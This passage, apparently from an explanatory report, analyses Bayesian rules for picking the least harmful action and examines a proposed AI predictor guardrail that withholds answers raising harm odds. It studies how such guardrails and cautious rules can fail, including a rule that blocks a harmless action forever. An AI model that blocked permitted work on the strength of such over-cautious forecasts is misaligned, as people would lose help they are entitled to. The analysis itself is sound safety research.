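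Sood and Best use the theorem to study a person who learns from a record of past cases, each pairing a state of the world with a message about it. The person estimates how likely each state is given the latest message, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In Proposition 1, they state that if the estimated probabilities converge to a limit at which only one action is best, the chosen action converges in probability to that action. The limit need not identify the state. For example, someone who learns only that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.7 can still settle on a verdict.

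The proof establishes the two conditions in turn. For any fixed action, the expected payoff converges because the probabilities do. If there are finitely many actions, this convergence is uniform, since the largest of finitely many vanishing errors also vanishes. If there are infinitely many, it is enough that the set of actions is compact (for doses, a closed and bounded range) and that payoffs satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast they can change between actions. Every action is then close to one on a finite grid, so accurate forecasts on the grid imply nearly accurate forecasts everywhere.

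Convergence of the forecast for each action separately does not ensure that the agent chooses the least harmful action when there are infinitely many to choose from. Suppose the coin is again fair and the prior over its probability of heads, p, is uniform. Action 0 has harm probability 0.1 under every model. For j = 1, 2, 3, ..., action j has harm probability 0.9 · (1 − j · |p − 0.5|), or zero where this is negative. Each of these actions has a true harm probability of 0.9, and its forecast tends to 0.9 as the data grow. But action 1,000 has zero harm probability under any model where p is more than 0.001 away from 0.5. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the agent still gives most of its weight to such models, so it forecasts a harm probability of only about 0.07 for that action. However much data the agent has, some action further along the list has a lower forecast harm than action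 0, and taking it means a regret of 0.8.

Shapiro and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the set of actions is compact and that harm is jointly continuous in the action and the parameter. They also give a simpler condition for problems in which harm is convex in the action under every model. In these problems, convergence at each action implies uniform convergence on a compact set.

The second condition, separation, follows if the set of actions is compact, harm is continuous and a₀ is the only minimiser. If a sequence of actions outside some neighbourhood of a₀ had harm approaching the minimum, then by compactness it would have a limit point outside that neighbourhood. By continuity, the limit point would have the lowest harm, which contradicts the uniqueness of a₀.

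Separation can fail when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose that under the true model action 0 is harmless and each action j ≥ 1 has harm probability 1/j, while under a rival model action 0 is certain to cause harm and all the others are harmless. As long as the rival model has any positive weight ε, the agent prefers every action beyond number 1/ε to action 0, so it never takes the one action that is truly harmless. Its regret still tends to zero as ε does, because the bound of ε/(1 − ε) requires neither compactness nor separation.

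*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) uses the same steps to show that Bayesian decisions converge to the decisions made by plugging in a single estimate. It assumes a compact set of actions, a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the action and continuous in the parameter, and a unique best action for each parameter value. There, the posterior concentrates because the prior allows for less and less error in the model, and the sample plays no part, but the step from posterior to action is the same whatever the cause.

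The available actions may change over time, as when a doctor considers a finer grid of doses each year. Cox (2022), in *A Generalized Argmax Theorem*, proves a version for this case. Every action in the limiting set must eventually have available actions arbitrarily close to it, and available actions must not keep returning close to any action outside that set. Cox requires tightness rather than a compact set of actions. Tightness means that, with probability as close to one as desired, the chosen action stays within some compact region at every sample size.

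Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*, state that the chosen action ends up in the set of best actions. When the possible actions form a continuum, this can be true only of the limit of the chosen actions. They simulate a newspaper seller who must choose each day's stock without knowing the average demand. Over 1,000 runs with approximate posteriors, the median distance between the chosen stock and the best stock shrinks quickly as data accumulate.

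Small errors in the action usually matter even less than their size suggests, because regret near a smooth minimum is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best action. When the seller's average demand is 1.47, each unsold paper costs 0.005 and each unit of unmet demand costs 0.1, the best stock is 4.48. Stocking half a unit more or less raises the expected cost by only about 2 per cent.

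### Ties

An agent can keep alternating between tied actions forever. Suppose a coin is fair, and two rival models with equal prior weights put its probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2. Actions A and B both have a true harm probability of 0.1, so the agent has zero regret whichever it chooses. The 0.8 model assigns a harm probability of 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, and the 0.2 model does the reverse. The averaging rule therefore chooses A whenever tails are ahead and B whenever heads are ahead. In an endless run of fair tosses, the lead changes infinitely often with probability one, so the agent never settles on one action, even though the weight of both rival models tends to zero.

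When several actions tie for best, the earlier proof still works if g is the gap between them and the next-best action. Once the odds against the true model fall below g, the agent chooses only among the tied actions. For a continuum of actions, *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) proves that the distance from the chosen action to the set of best actions tends to zero. The agent may still approach different members of the set at different times, and may never approach some of them.

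Two actions that are equally good for the agent may not be equally good for other people. Sood and Best discuss a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, and a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. If the judge knew how the prosecutor chose whom to accuse, the prosecutor would do best by accusing all the guilty and just enough of the innocent that half of the accused were guilty. But their judge has to estimate that share from past cases. The estimate is too low about half the time, however many past cases there are, so the probability of conviction tends to one half. The judge loses nothing, because the two verdicts are equally likely to be wrong, but whether the defendant is convicted depends on sampling error.

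*A continuous mapping theorem for the smallest argmax functional* (2011) selects the smallest maximiser when a function has several. A fixed order of preference also works for the single-model rule, because its forecasts for tied actions are exactly equal once the true model leads. A fixed order alone seldom helps the averaging rule, whose forecasts for tied actions nearly always differ slightly, so that rule also needs a tolerance. For example, the agent could go down a fixed list and take the first action whose forecast is within t of the lowest, letting t shrink to zero more slowly than the forecast errors do. With finitely many actions, all the tied ones eventually fall within the tolerance and all the others outside it, so the agent settles on the first tied action on the list.

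### Gaps close to zero

A small gap delays the right choice by an amount that depends on the models. In the coin example, the gap doesn't affect how easy the models are to tell apart, and the odds against the true model shrink exponentially. Dividing the gap by ten therefore adds only about ten tosses before the bound guarantees the right action.

The delay is much longer if the gap is small because the models themselves are nearly alike. Suppose action A causes harm with probability p, the coin's probability of heads, and action B causes harm with probability 0.5, so the gap is |p − 0.5|. An agent with a uniform prior over p chooses A if it has seen more tails than heads, and B if it has seen more heads. After 10,000 tosses, its performance depends on the gap as follows.

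| Harm gap | Probability of the wrong action | Expected harm regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.004 | 0.21 | 0.0008 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.00005 |

More tosses would improve every row, but no fixed number would make the error probability small for all gaps. Expected regret, however, tends to zero uniformly, because its largest value over all gaps is about 0.085/√n after n tosses.

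This depends on harm varying smoothly with p, and it doesn't in the first section's example, where rival models come arbitrarily close to a fair coin. Models that are hard to tell apart are dangerous only when they predict substantially different harm.

### Harm without an upper limit

So far harm has been an event, whose probability cannot exceed one. If harm is instead an amount, such as the number of people injured, a model with a tiny posterior weight can dominate the average. For amounts up to a maximum M, the same proof shows that the averaging rule is right once the odds against the true model fall below g/M, but if there is no maximum, the rule may never be right.

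Suppose the true model is a fair coin and there are infinitely many rival models. Rival k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., has heads probability 0.5 + 1/(k + 2). The true model has prior weight 1/2, and rival k has prior weight 2^(−k)/2. Action A causes no harm under the true model but harm of 4^k under rival k. Action B causes harm of 1 under every model. The posterior concentrates on the true model because the models are distinct, there are countably many of them, and the true one has positive prior weight.

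Yet the expected harm of A is infinite after any finite number of tosses. Rivals with large k are almost fair, so for any fixed data their likelihood approaches that of the true model, and their posterior weights are nearly proportional to 2^(−k). Multiplying by the harm, 4^k, gives terms that grow like 2^k, so the sum diverges. More tosses reduce the weight of each rival, but rivals with large enough k still keep almost all of their prior weight relative to the true model.

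After 100 balanced tosses, the true model has a weight of 0.997. Rival 10 alone still adds about 250 to the expected harm of A, and rival 20 adds about 690,000. The averaging rule chooses B forever, with a regret of 1. This is correct at every step by the agent's own beliefs, because it expects infinite harm from A. If B also had infinite expected harm, the rule could not rank the two actions. The single-model rule avoids these problems and chooses A once the true model has the most weight.

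A cap on harm restores convergence, but a high cap can make it slow. If the list stopped at rival 20, the agent would switch to A after about 3,400 balanced tosses. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by defining harm as a yes-or-no event. Their forecasts then do not distinguish a minor injury from a catastrophe if both count as harm, so the definition needs a threshold for how serious an outcome must be to count.

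Jaiswal and colleagues assume uniform integrability, which is a weaker condition than a cap. For any small amount, there must be a level L such that models with harm above L contribute no more than that amount to the average at any stage of learning. Rivals with harm of at most L contribute no more than L · ε, which tends to zero with ε. Together, these two bounds make the forecast accurate. The example violates the condition because the rivals with harm above any level L contribute an infinite amount at every stage.

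With countably many models, it is enough that the agent's expected harm from each action is finite before it sees any data. This follows from a martingale argument like Doob's, which Wu and colleagues apply to the Lipschitz constant of the loss but which also works for harm. The posterior average of a quantity with a finite prior mean is a martingale, and it converges to the quantity's true value if the data eventually identify the model. For example, if A's harm under rival k were 1.5^k, the harm would still have no upper limit, but its expected value would start at 1.5. After 100 balanced tosses it would be about 0.14, and the agent would choose A.

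Some unbounded losses cause no trouble for a different reason. Andrews and colleagues give the example of setting a subsidy when the loss is its squared distance from an unknown ideal level. This loss is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, but the best decision is the posterior mean, which equals the limiting decision at every stage in their example with normal distributions.

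## Finite data and approximate posteriors

The single-model rule and the averaging rule both reach the least harmful action once the true model has nearly all the posterior weight. Most agents have to act before then, and many can only approximate their posterior.

Suppose one model has posterior weight 0.9 and predicts that action A is harmless. A second model has weight 0.1 and gives A a harm probability of 0.5. Action B has a harm probability of 0.02 under both. The single-model rule uses only the first model and chooses A. The averaging rule gives A a harm probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.02 for B, and chooses B.

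If the weights are accurate, the second model is true in one out of ten such cases. Choosing A has a regret of 0.48 in that case and zero in the other nine, or 0.048 on average. Choosing B has a regret of 0.02 in nine cases and zero in the tenth, or 0.018 on average. The averaging rule chooses B, so it picks the more harmful action nine times out of ten, but its expected regret is less than half that of choosing A.

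The single-model rule would choose A even if the second model predicted certain harm. The averaging rule switches to A only when the second model's weight falls below 0.04. If the first model is true and the two models differ as much as the fair coin and the 0.8 coin, the switch takes four or five tosses on average. If they differ only as much as a fair coin and a 0.51 coin, it takes about 4,900 tosses.

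### When the two rules agree

The rules always agree if harm is linear in the unknown parameter and the single model is the one at the posterior mean. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, p, sees three heads in ten tosses, so its posterior mean for p is 4/12, or 0.333. If action A causes harm with probability p, both rules forecast a 0.333 probability of harm, because the average of a linear function is the function's value at the average.

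Other estimates can lead to a different choice even when harm is linear. An agent that used the observed share of heads, 0.3, would prefer A to an alternative with a harm probability of 0.32, but an agent that used the averaging rule would not.

If A causes harm only when two further tosses both land heads, its harm probability is p², which is not linear in p. Squaring the posterior mean gives 0.111, whereas averaging p² over the posterior gives 0.128. The difference, 0.017, is the posterior variance of p. If the alternative had a harm probability of 0.12, the single-model rule would select A and the averaging rule would select the alternative. With 30 heads in 100 tosses, the difference would be only 0.002. In general, using the posterior mean understates harm that is convex in the parameter and overstates harm that is concave.

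### A plug-in rule with unbounded risk

Ignoring the variance can increase the loss much more when the loss has no upper limit. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* gives the example of a policymaker who wants to move an outcome by exactly 1. Setting a policy instrument to *a* moves the outcome by θ*a*, where θ is unknown, and the loss is (1 − θ*a*)². The best setting is 1/θ. The policymaker's estimate of θ, X, is normally distributed around θ with a known standard deviation σ.

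The plug-in rule sets a = 1/X. Under a flat prior, the posterior for θ is normal with mean X and variance σ², so the average loss from setting a is

1 − 2aX + a²(X² + σ²)

This is lowest at a = X/(X² + σ²), which the paper calls the cautious rule. It is the averaging rule for this problem and differs from the plug-in rule only by the σ² in the denominator.

When X is close to zero, the plug-in action is very large. Such values of X are likely enough to make the plug-in rule's expected loss infinite for every nonzero θ, however small σ is. The cautious action never exceeds 1/(2σ) in absolute value. As σ tends to zero, both actions converge in probability to 1/θ, and the cautious rule's expected loss tends to zero, but the plug-in rule's expected loss remains infinite. So when losses are unbounded, the action can converge without the expected loss converging.

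An infinite expected loss can come from events too rare to matter in practice, so it helps to know how often the plug-in rule does worse than inaction. For positive θ, it does so whenever X is below θ/2. The probability of this is 30.9 per cent when θ equals σ and about three in ten million when θ is ten times σ. The cautious rule does worse than inaction only when the estimate has the wrong sign, which has a probability of 15.9 per cent when θ equals σ. These frequencies are more relevant than the infinite loss when harm is a yes-or-no event, because expected harm then cannot exceed one.

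The paper extends the analysis to several instruments and targets. With one instrument, the plug-in rule's expected loss is infinite for one or two targets and finite for three or more. Even when the loss is finite, some patterns of correlation between the estimation errors can make it arbitrarily large, however small the total noise.

Doing nothing has the lowest worst-case expected loss of any rule, and with two or more targets it is the only rule that does. The instrument might move two targets in opposite directions, so any gain on one is a loss on the other, and reacting to the data then only adds noise. But doing nothing wastes the data when the instrument works well. For one instrument and symmetric errors, the paper proves that the cautious rule's expected loss is never more than 16.9 per cent above that of doing nothing. For normal errors, a numerical search gives a limit of 10.4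 per cent.

These limits assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. With a single target, if the estimate might have any bias, doing nothing becomes the only rule with the best worst case. The cautious rule allows for noise the policymaker knows about, but not for bias.

In the paper's monetary-policy application, a central bank makes a one-off change in its interest rate to bring unemployment and inflation closer to target over 20 quarters. Estimates from US data imply a cautious action about 71 per cent as large as the plug-in action. To compare the two rules where the truth is known, the paper treats a fitted statistical model of the economy as the true one and simulates 10,000 histories from it. In each history, the central bank re-estimates the effects of its policy and applies both rules to forecasts from 90 dates between 1980 and 2022.

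The cautious rule had the smaller loss in 49.8 per cent of cases, but on average the plug-in rule's loss was higher by 10.2 per cent of the loss from doing nothing. This average difference was equivalent to an unemployment or inflation gap of 0.47 percentage points lasting five years. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the plug-in rule's excess loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing.

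### Decisions from variational approximations

The averaging rule needs a posterior, and computing one exactly means summing or integrating over every candidate model, which takes too much computation for most realistic problems. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, such as the normal distributions. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ posterior), which is the average of log(q/posterior) under the approximation q. The agent can minimise this divergence without knowing the posterior's normalising constant, because that constant adds the same amount for every q.

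Jaiswal and colleagues study two ways of choosing an action with such approximations. The ordinary method finds q first and then minimises the harm averaged over q. The loss-calibrated method, which Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2011, fits a separate q for each action. Let G(a, θ) be the expected loss from action a when the parameter is θ, and assume that it is always positive. For each action, the method finds the q that maximises

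(average of log G(a, θ) under q) − (divergence of the posterior from q)

and then chooses the action for which this maximum is smallest. The maximum never exceeds the logarithm of the true posterior average of G. It equals that logarithm if the family contains the distribution proportional to G times the posterior, so each approximation leans towards models under which the action is costly. But because the method compares lower bounds, it can favour an action simply because the bound for that action is too low.

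Both methods lead to the right action as data accumulate, under these main assumptions:

- The prior density is bounded, continuous and positive near the true parameter.
- The likelihood is approximately normal in shape near the truth when the sample is large.
- The family contains distributions centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate whose width shrinks like 1/√n.
- The loss is continuous in the action, locally Lipschitz in the parameter and uniformly integrable.
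- The set of actions is compact.

The proof first shows that q concentrates on the true parameter. The exact posterior concentrates there, so if q did not, it would keep some weight where the posterior has almost none, and the divergence would grow without limit. Under the third assumption, however, the family contains distributions that narrow at the same rate as the posterior, and their divergence stays bounded. Since q has the smallest divergence in the family, its divergence is also bounded, so q must concentrate on the true parameter. Loss calibration doesn't change this, because multiplying the posterior by G is equivalent to changing the prior, whose influence vanishes as data accumulate. The forecasts then converge uniformly over the actions, and the argument in the previous section gives the choice of action.

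The theorem applies to the best q in the family, but practical algorithms guarantee only a local optimum, which may be a poor approximation. Jaiswal and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

In *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) bound the squared error in the forecast loss for a finite sample of size n. The error is taken at the action where it is largest and averaged over the approximate posterior q. For ordinary variational Bayes, the bound is a constant times the sum of two terms. The first depends on how quickly the data distinguish the truth from other parameter values, and cannot be smaller than 1/n. The second is the expected divergence between the posterior and the best member of the approximating family, divided by n. If that divergence stays bounded as n grows, the approximation adds a term of order 1/n to the bound. If it grows in proportion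 to n, the bound does not shrink to zero.

### Missing models and spurious ones

A good approximation by this measure can still leave out the model that matters most for the decision. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that ordinary variational Bayes fits the highest peak of the posterior, which may not be the most relevant one. In the example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, an approximation that can hold only one model will hold the first, with a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. But the forecast for action A drops from 0.05 to zero, and the averaging rule then makes the same choice as the single-model rule. The divergence is small because it is an average under q, so models to which q gives no weight contribute nothing. The divergence in the opposite direction, averaged under the posterior, would be infinite.

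In his 2024 proposal, Bengio treated a missing hypothesis as more dangerous than a spurious one. In the example, if the approximation omits the second model and that model is true, the agent chooses A with a regret of 0.48. If the second model is spurious but the agent gives it a weight of 0.1, the agent chooses B with a regret of 0.02. More data will also tend to reduce the weight of a spurious model, but will not restore a missing one unless the agent looks for it again.

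This comparison depends on B being fairly safe. If B were dangerous, a false warning about A could do as much damage as a missed one. A false model that predicts no harm can also take weight away from a model that correctly predicts harm, which lowers the averaged forecast of harm.

### A predictor trained towards the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the earlier proposal into a design for an AI system. Its core is a predictor Q that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the exact posterior probability, Pₙ, given a fixed dataset of n records. The records distinguish direct observations from claims, so a false claim in the data is evidence only that someone made it. "Disinterested" means that training must not reward the predictor for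 the effects its answers have on the world, so as not to give it an incentive to distort its forecasts of harm.

The paper defines epistemic caution in terms of confident answers that the posterior does not support. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, Q fails on a question in either of two cases:

- Q's answer is below ρ/2 but the posterior probability is above ρ.
- Q's answer is above 1 − ρ/2 but the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

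For example, with ρ = 0.1, Q fails if it gives a harm probability of 0.04 when the posterior probability is 0.12. Q is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions it receives in use tends to zero as training continues. Small values of ρ matter because a small error can change the action. In the earlier example, a forecast of zero instead of 0.05 for action A is enough to change the action, but it is a failure only at ρ = 0.04, not at ρ = 0.1.

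The proof that training produces such a predictor is short. Every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, and the paper assumes that the share of questions with errors above any fixed size tends to zero. The result therefore depends on this assumption, which still permits confident errors on rare questions, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors are a particular problem for an agent that picks the action with the lowest of many forecasts. If one forecast in a thousand is far too low and the agent compares a thousand actions, it will often choose an action because its forecast is wrong.

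The design uses the predictor as a guardrail on its own answers. Before releasing an answer, the system uses Q to estimate the probability of a specified harmful event in two cases, one where it releases the answer and one where it withholds it. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Doubling the odds adds 0.693 to the log-odds whether the event's initial probability is one in a million or one in two, so the guardrail responds to relative increases in the odds of harm. The design assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default.

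A guardrail of this kind fails if Q underestimates harm. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a second threshold, compared with withholding every answer. This threshold applies to all the released answers together, and the probabilities come from the exact posterior Pₙ.

The safety theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and uses two quantities:

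- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictor is initialised at random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band, at any step.

At every step of training, the probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R, because it is a weighted average of the shares of dangerous predictors in each band, and each share is at most C × R. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand.

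The result therefore depends on whether C and R are small, which the paper argues but does not prove. It argues that C is small because training has no signal that rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. It argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In its hypothetical example, the harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power −20,000.

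The paper gives this figure only to indicate scale and does not assume that the errors are independent. But a missing model would make the errors occur together. A predictor that gave no weight to the hypothesis that gradual influence harms users could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one omission. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a predictor would count as dangerous and would still have to be rare within its band. They also accept that the estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors have little effect on the training loss. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

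The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on C being small. With enough computation, Q approaches Pₙ, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result also requires the assumption that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer individually does not ensure that. For example, if 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, the odds of harm rise by a factor of 2.7.

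### More data and more computation

The error in a harm forecast has two parts. The first is the difference between the approximate and exact posterior forecasts, which more computation can reduce. The second is the difference between the exact posterior forecast and the truth, which more data can reduce.

The coin example in the first section involved only a shortage of data, because the agent computed its posterior exactly.

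The safety theorem, by contrast, concerns only the error from approximating the posterior. Because it classifies predictors as dangerous using Pₙ, a predictor can count as safe and still cause serious harm that the exact posterior did not predict. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not establish whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. They treat convergence in data separately. For statements whose truth the data eventually settle, Q approaches the right answer as data and computation both grow, if the data are informative and the candidates include a correct model.

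More data cannot correct for an approximation that stays crude. Suppose an agent approximates its posterior for a fair coin's probability of heads by a normal distribution whose standard deviation cannot go below 0.1. Action A causes harm if two further tosses both land heads, so its true harm probability is 0.25. Action B has a harm probability of 0.255. The approximation keeps a variance of at least 0.01 however many tosses the agent sees, so the forecast for A settles at 0.26. The agent therefore settles on B, although the exact posterior would eventually lead it to choose A.

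## Rules that listen to the most alarming plausible model

In their committee argument, Bengio and colleagues favour following the most alarming plausible model instead of averaging over all plausible models. The joint-score, most-alarming-model and credible-set rules apply this idea differently. With enough independent data, the joint-score and credible-set rules lead the agent to the least harmful action, but the most-alarming-model rule can make it avoid a harmless action forever.

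### Three formulas

The joint score of an action a, with the maximum taken over all candidate models m, is

J(a) = max p(m | D) · h(a, m)

The joint-score rule minimises J(a). The most-alarming-model rule instead minimises the forecast of the model m̃ that produces this maximum:

F(a) = h(a, m̃)

Each action has its own m̃, so the agent may compare forecasts that come from different models.

For the credible-set rule, the agent lists the models from the highest posterior weight to the lowest and keeps a running total of the weights. A model stays in the set C if its weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes its own weight. Once one model fails this test, all later ones fail too, because they have no more weight and face a larger total. The forecast is the worst one in the set:

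W(a) = max h(a, m), over the models m in C

With α = 1, only the leading model stays, which gives the single-model rule. A smaller α admits more models, but the set is always finite because each model after the first multiplies the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − α), and that total cannot exceed one. If α is 0.05 and the leading model has a weight of 0.1, the set contains at most 45 models.

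In the first section's example of ten equally plausible models, only one of which predicts harm from action A, the joint scores are 0.09 for A and 0.01 for B. The other two cautious rules give 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Under all three rules the agent chooses B, whereas under the averaging rule it chooses A. By the agent's own beliefs, choosing B raises the expected probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.10, but avoids a one-in-ten chance that the action it takes has a 0.9 probability of harm.

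### The harm bound

Bengio and colleagues prove a general lemma about the most alarming model (their Lemma 3.2). It has the same premises as their concentration theorem. Let f(m, D) be any bounded, non-negative quantity that depends on the model and the data. With probability one, there is a number of observations N after which every model m̃ that maximises p(m | D) · f(m, D) satisfies

f(m̃, D) ≥ f(m₀, D)

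The proof starts from the fact that the true model eventually has the highest posterior weight. From then on,

p(m₀ | D) · f(m̃, D) ≥ p(m̃ | D) · f(m̃, D) ≥ p(m₀ | D) · f(m₀, D)

The first inequality holds because m₀ has at least as much weight as m̃, and the second because m̃ maximises the product. Dividing by p(m₀ | D) > 0 gives the lemma. If f is the harm probability of action a, the lemma becomes Proposition 3.3 of the paper: after enough data, F(a) is at least the true harm probability h(a, m₀).

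The proof uses no property of the action, so the same N works for all actions, even if there are infinitely many. An agent that chooses the action with the lowest forecast F(a) therefore eventually takes only actions whose true harm probability is at most F(a).

But N depends on the data, and the agent cannot tell whether it has passed N. In the coin example, the fair coin has the higher posterior weight after ten tosses with probability 0.83. Before the true model has the highest posterior weight, F(a) can be too low. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.2 and gives an action a harm probability of 0.5, while a rival has a weight of 0.8 and gives it 0.2. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.10 and 0.16, so the rule uses the rival's forecast of 0.2, less than half the true probability.

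The bound is also one-sided. A forecast of certain harm from every action would satisfy it but would be useless for choosing between actions. A proof that a rule finds the least harmful action must also show that the rule's forecasts are not too high.

### A harmless action that the agent never takes

Whether F(a) becomes accurate depends on whether the true harm probability is positive. Suppose again that the rivals have a combined posterior weight of ε. The true model's product is (1 − ε) · h(a, m₀), and no rival's product exceeds ε. If h(a, m₀) is positive, the true model has the largest product once the odds against it, ε/(1 − ε), fall below h(a, m₀). From then on, F(a) equals h(a, m₀).

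If h(a, m₀) is zero, the true model's product is zero whatever its weight. Any rival with nonzero weight that predicts harm from the action then has a larger product. The rule selects such a rival and uses its harm forecast without scaling it by the rival's weight. Proposition 3.3 still holds, because this forecast is higher than the true model's forecast of zero.

The coin example has this form. Action A is harmless if the coin is fair, so the rule always judges A by the rival model, the 0.8 coin. After 100 tosses the rival's odds are typically about 2 in 10 billion, but F(A) is still 0.9 and F(B) is 0.1, so the agent chooses B. It becomes practically certain of the true model but still incurs a regret of 0.1 at every step. A guardrail that blocked actions with F(a) above 0.2 would likewise block A forever and allow B.

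The agent avoids this failure if the data rule out the rival completely, as a single tail rules out a two-headed coin, or if the rival's forecast is too mild to change the ranking. For example, the agent would choose A if the rival assigned A a harm probability of 0.05.

A tiny true risk also prevents it. If A had a harm probability of 0.01 under the fair coin, the agent would start choosing it at the 22nd toss, given balanced data. With a harm probability of 0.001 the switch would come at the 32nd toss, and with one in a million at the 62nd. Dividing the probability by ten delays the switch by about ten tosses, and with a probability of zero the agent would never switch.

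The rule can therefore prefer an action that is at least as harmful as another under every model and more harmful under one. Suppose the coin example also has an action C, with harm probability 0.05 under the fair coin and 0.9 under the rival. C is more harmful than A under the fair coin and equally harmful under the rival. But from the 14th balanced toss the fair coin has the larger product for C, so F(C) is 0.05 while F(A) remains 0.9, and the agent chooses C. The rule thus violates a condition that *Likelihood decision functions* (Cattaneo, 2013) places on the decision criteria it studies. The paper considers it unreasonable to prefer an action whose loss is at least as high as another's under every model.

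A simple repair is for the agent to add a small constant c to every model's harm forecast before looking for the largest product. This doesn't change which action is least harmful, but it makes the true model's product at least (1 − ε) · c. No rival's product exceeds ε · (1 + c), so the agent selects the true model for every action once the odds against that model fall below c/(1 + c). With c = 0.01, the agent in the coin example switches to A at the 22nd balanced toss. With a larger c, it would switch sooner but also dismiss correct warnings sooner.

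### Convergence of the joint score

The joint-score rule needs no repair, because it keeps the posterior weight in the score. As the rival coin's weight shrinks, so does its contribution to the score of A. In general, the true model contributes (1 − ε) · h(a, m₀) and each rival contributes at most ε, so

(1 − ε) · h(a, m₀) ≤ J(a) ≤ max{(1 − ε) · h(a, m₀), ε}

J(a) therefore differs from the true harm probability by at most ε, for every action.

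Let â be the action with the lowest joint score and a₀ the harm-minimising action. Then (1 − ε) · h(â, m₀) ≤ J(â) ≤ J(a₀). If J(a₀) ≤ (1 − ε) · h(a₀, m₀), â is as good as a₀. Otherwise J(a₀) ≤ ε, so the true harm probability of â is at most ε/(1 − ε). In both cases the regret is at most ε/(1 − ε), the odds against the true model, so it tends to zero.

With finitely many actions, an agent using the joint-score rule chooses correctly once these odds fall below the true harm probability of the second-best action. The threshold for the averaging rule was the harm gap, which can be much smaller. If the best action has a harm probability of 0.30 and the next best 0.31, the averaging rule is guaranteed to choose correctly once the odds fall below 0.01, and the joint-score rule once they fall below 0.31. When every action is fairly dangerous, a rival model with little weight cannot produce the largest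 product, so it does not affect the joint-score rule's choice.

For the same reason, the joint-score rule can underrate a harm that many models predict. Suppose the leading model has a weight of 0.5 and predicts that A is harmless, while ten others with weights of 0.05 each predict that A is certain to cause harm. All eleven give B a harm probability of 0.2. The joint scores are 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, so the agent chooses A even though it assigns A a 0.5 probability of harm. The averaging rule compares that 0.5 with 0.2 for B and chooses B. If the agent treated the ten similar models as one with a weight of 0.5, the joint score of A would also be 0.5.

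Under the joint-score rule, harm that the agent cannot affect can also change its choice. After eight balanced tosses in the coin example, the scores are 0.129 for A and 0.086 for B, so the agent chooses B. If an unrelated hazard added 0.1 to every harm probability, the scores would be 0.144 for A and 0.171 for B, and the agent would choose A. *Likelihood-based evaluations* (Cattaneo, 2008) points out the same defect in a closely related criterion.

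### Convergence of the credible set

Once ε is below both α and one half, the credible set contains only the true model. The true model comes first in the list, with a weight of 1 − ε. If the next model has a weight of q, its share of the running total is q/(1 − ε + q). This share increases with q, and q cannot exceed ε, so the share is at most ε. Because ε is below α, the model fails the test, and so do all later models.

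From that point W(a) equals h(a, m₀) for every action, and the rule chooses a₀ however small the harm gap is. This holds even when harm has no upper limit. In the earlier example where rival k predicted harm of 4^k from action A, A's joint score is infinite after any amount of data, so the joint-score rule chooses B forever, as the averaging rule does. The credible-set rule with α = 0.05 excludes all the rivals after 100 balanced tosses and chooses A.

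In the original coin example, the three cautious rules choose as follows on balanced data.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Weight of the rival | J(A) | J(B) | Joint-score rule | Credible-set rule, α = 0.05 | Most-alarming-model rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.086 | B | B | B |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.090 | A | B | B |
| 12 | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.094 | A | B | B |
| 14 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.096 | A | A | B |

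The credible-set rule gives a model just above the cut-off the same influence as the leading one and ignores a model just below it. This can make an agent's choices inconsistent: it may choose one action even though it would prefer another whether it learned that the leading model was true or false. Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Action D has harm probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 under them, and action E has 0.01, 0.1 and 0.6. With α = 0.05 the third model drops out, so the worst forecasts are 0.5 for D and 0.1 for E, and the agent chooses E. If it learned that the first model was true, it would prefer D. If it learned that the first model was false, the other two would have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and both would stay in the set. The worst forecasts would then be 0.5 for D and 0.6 for E, so it would again prefer D.

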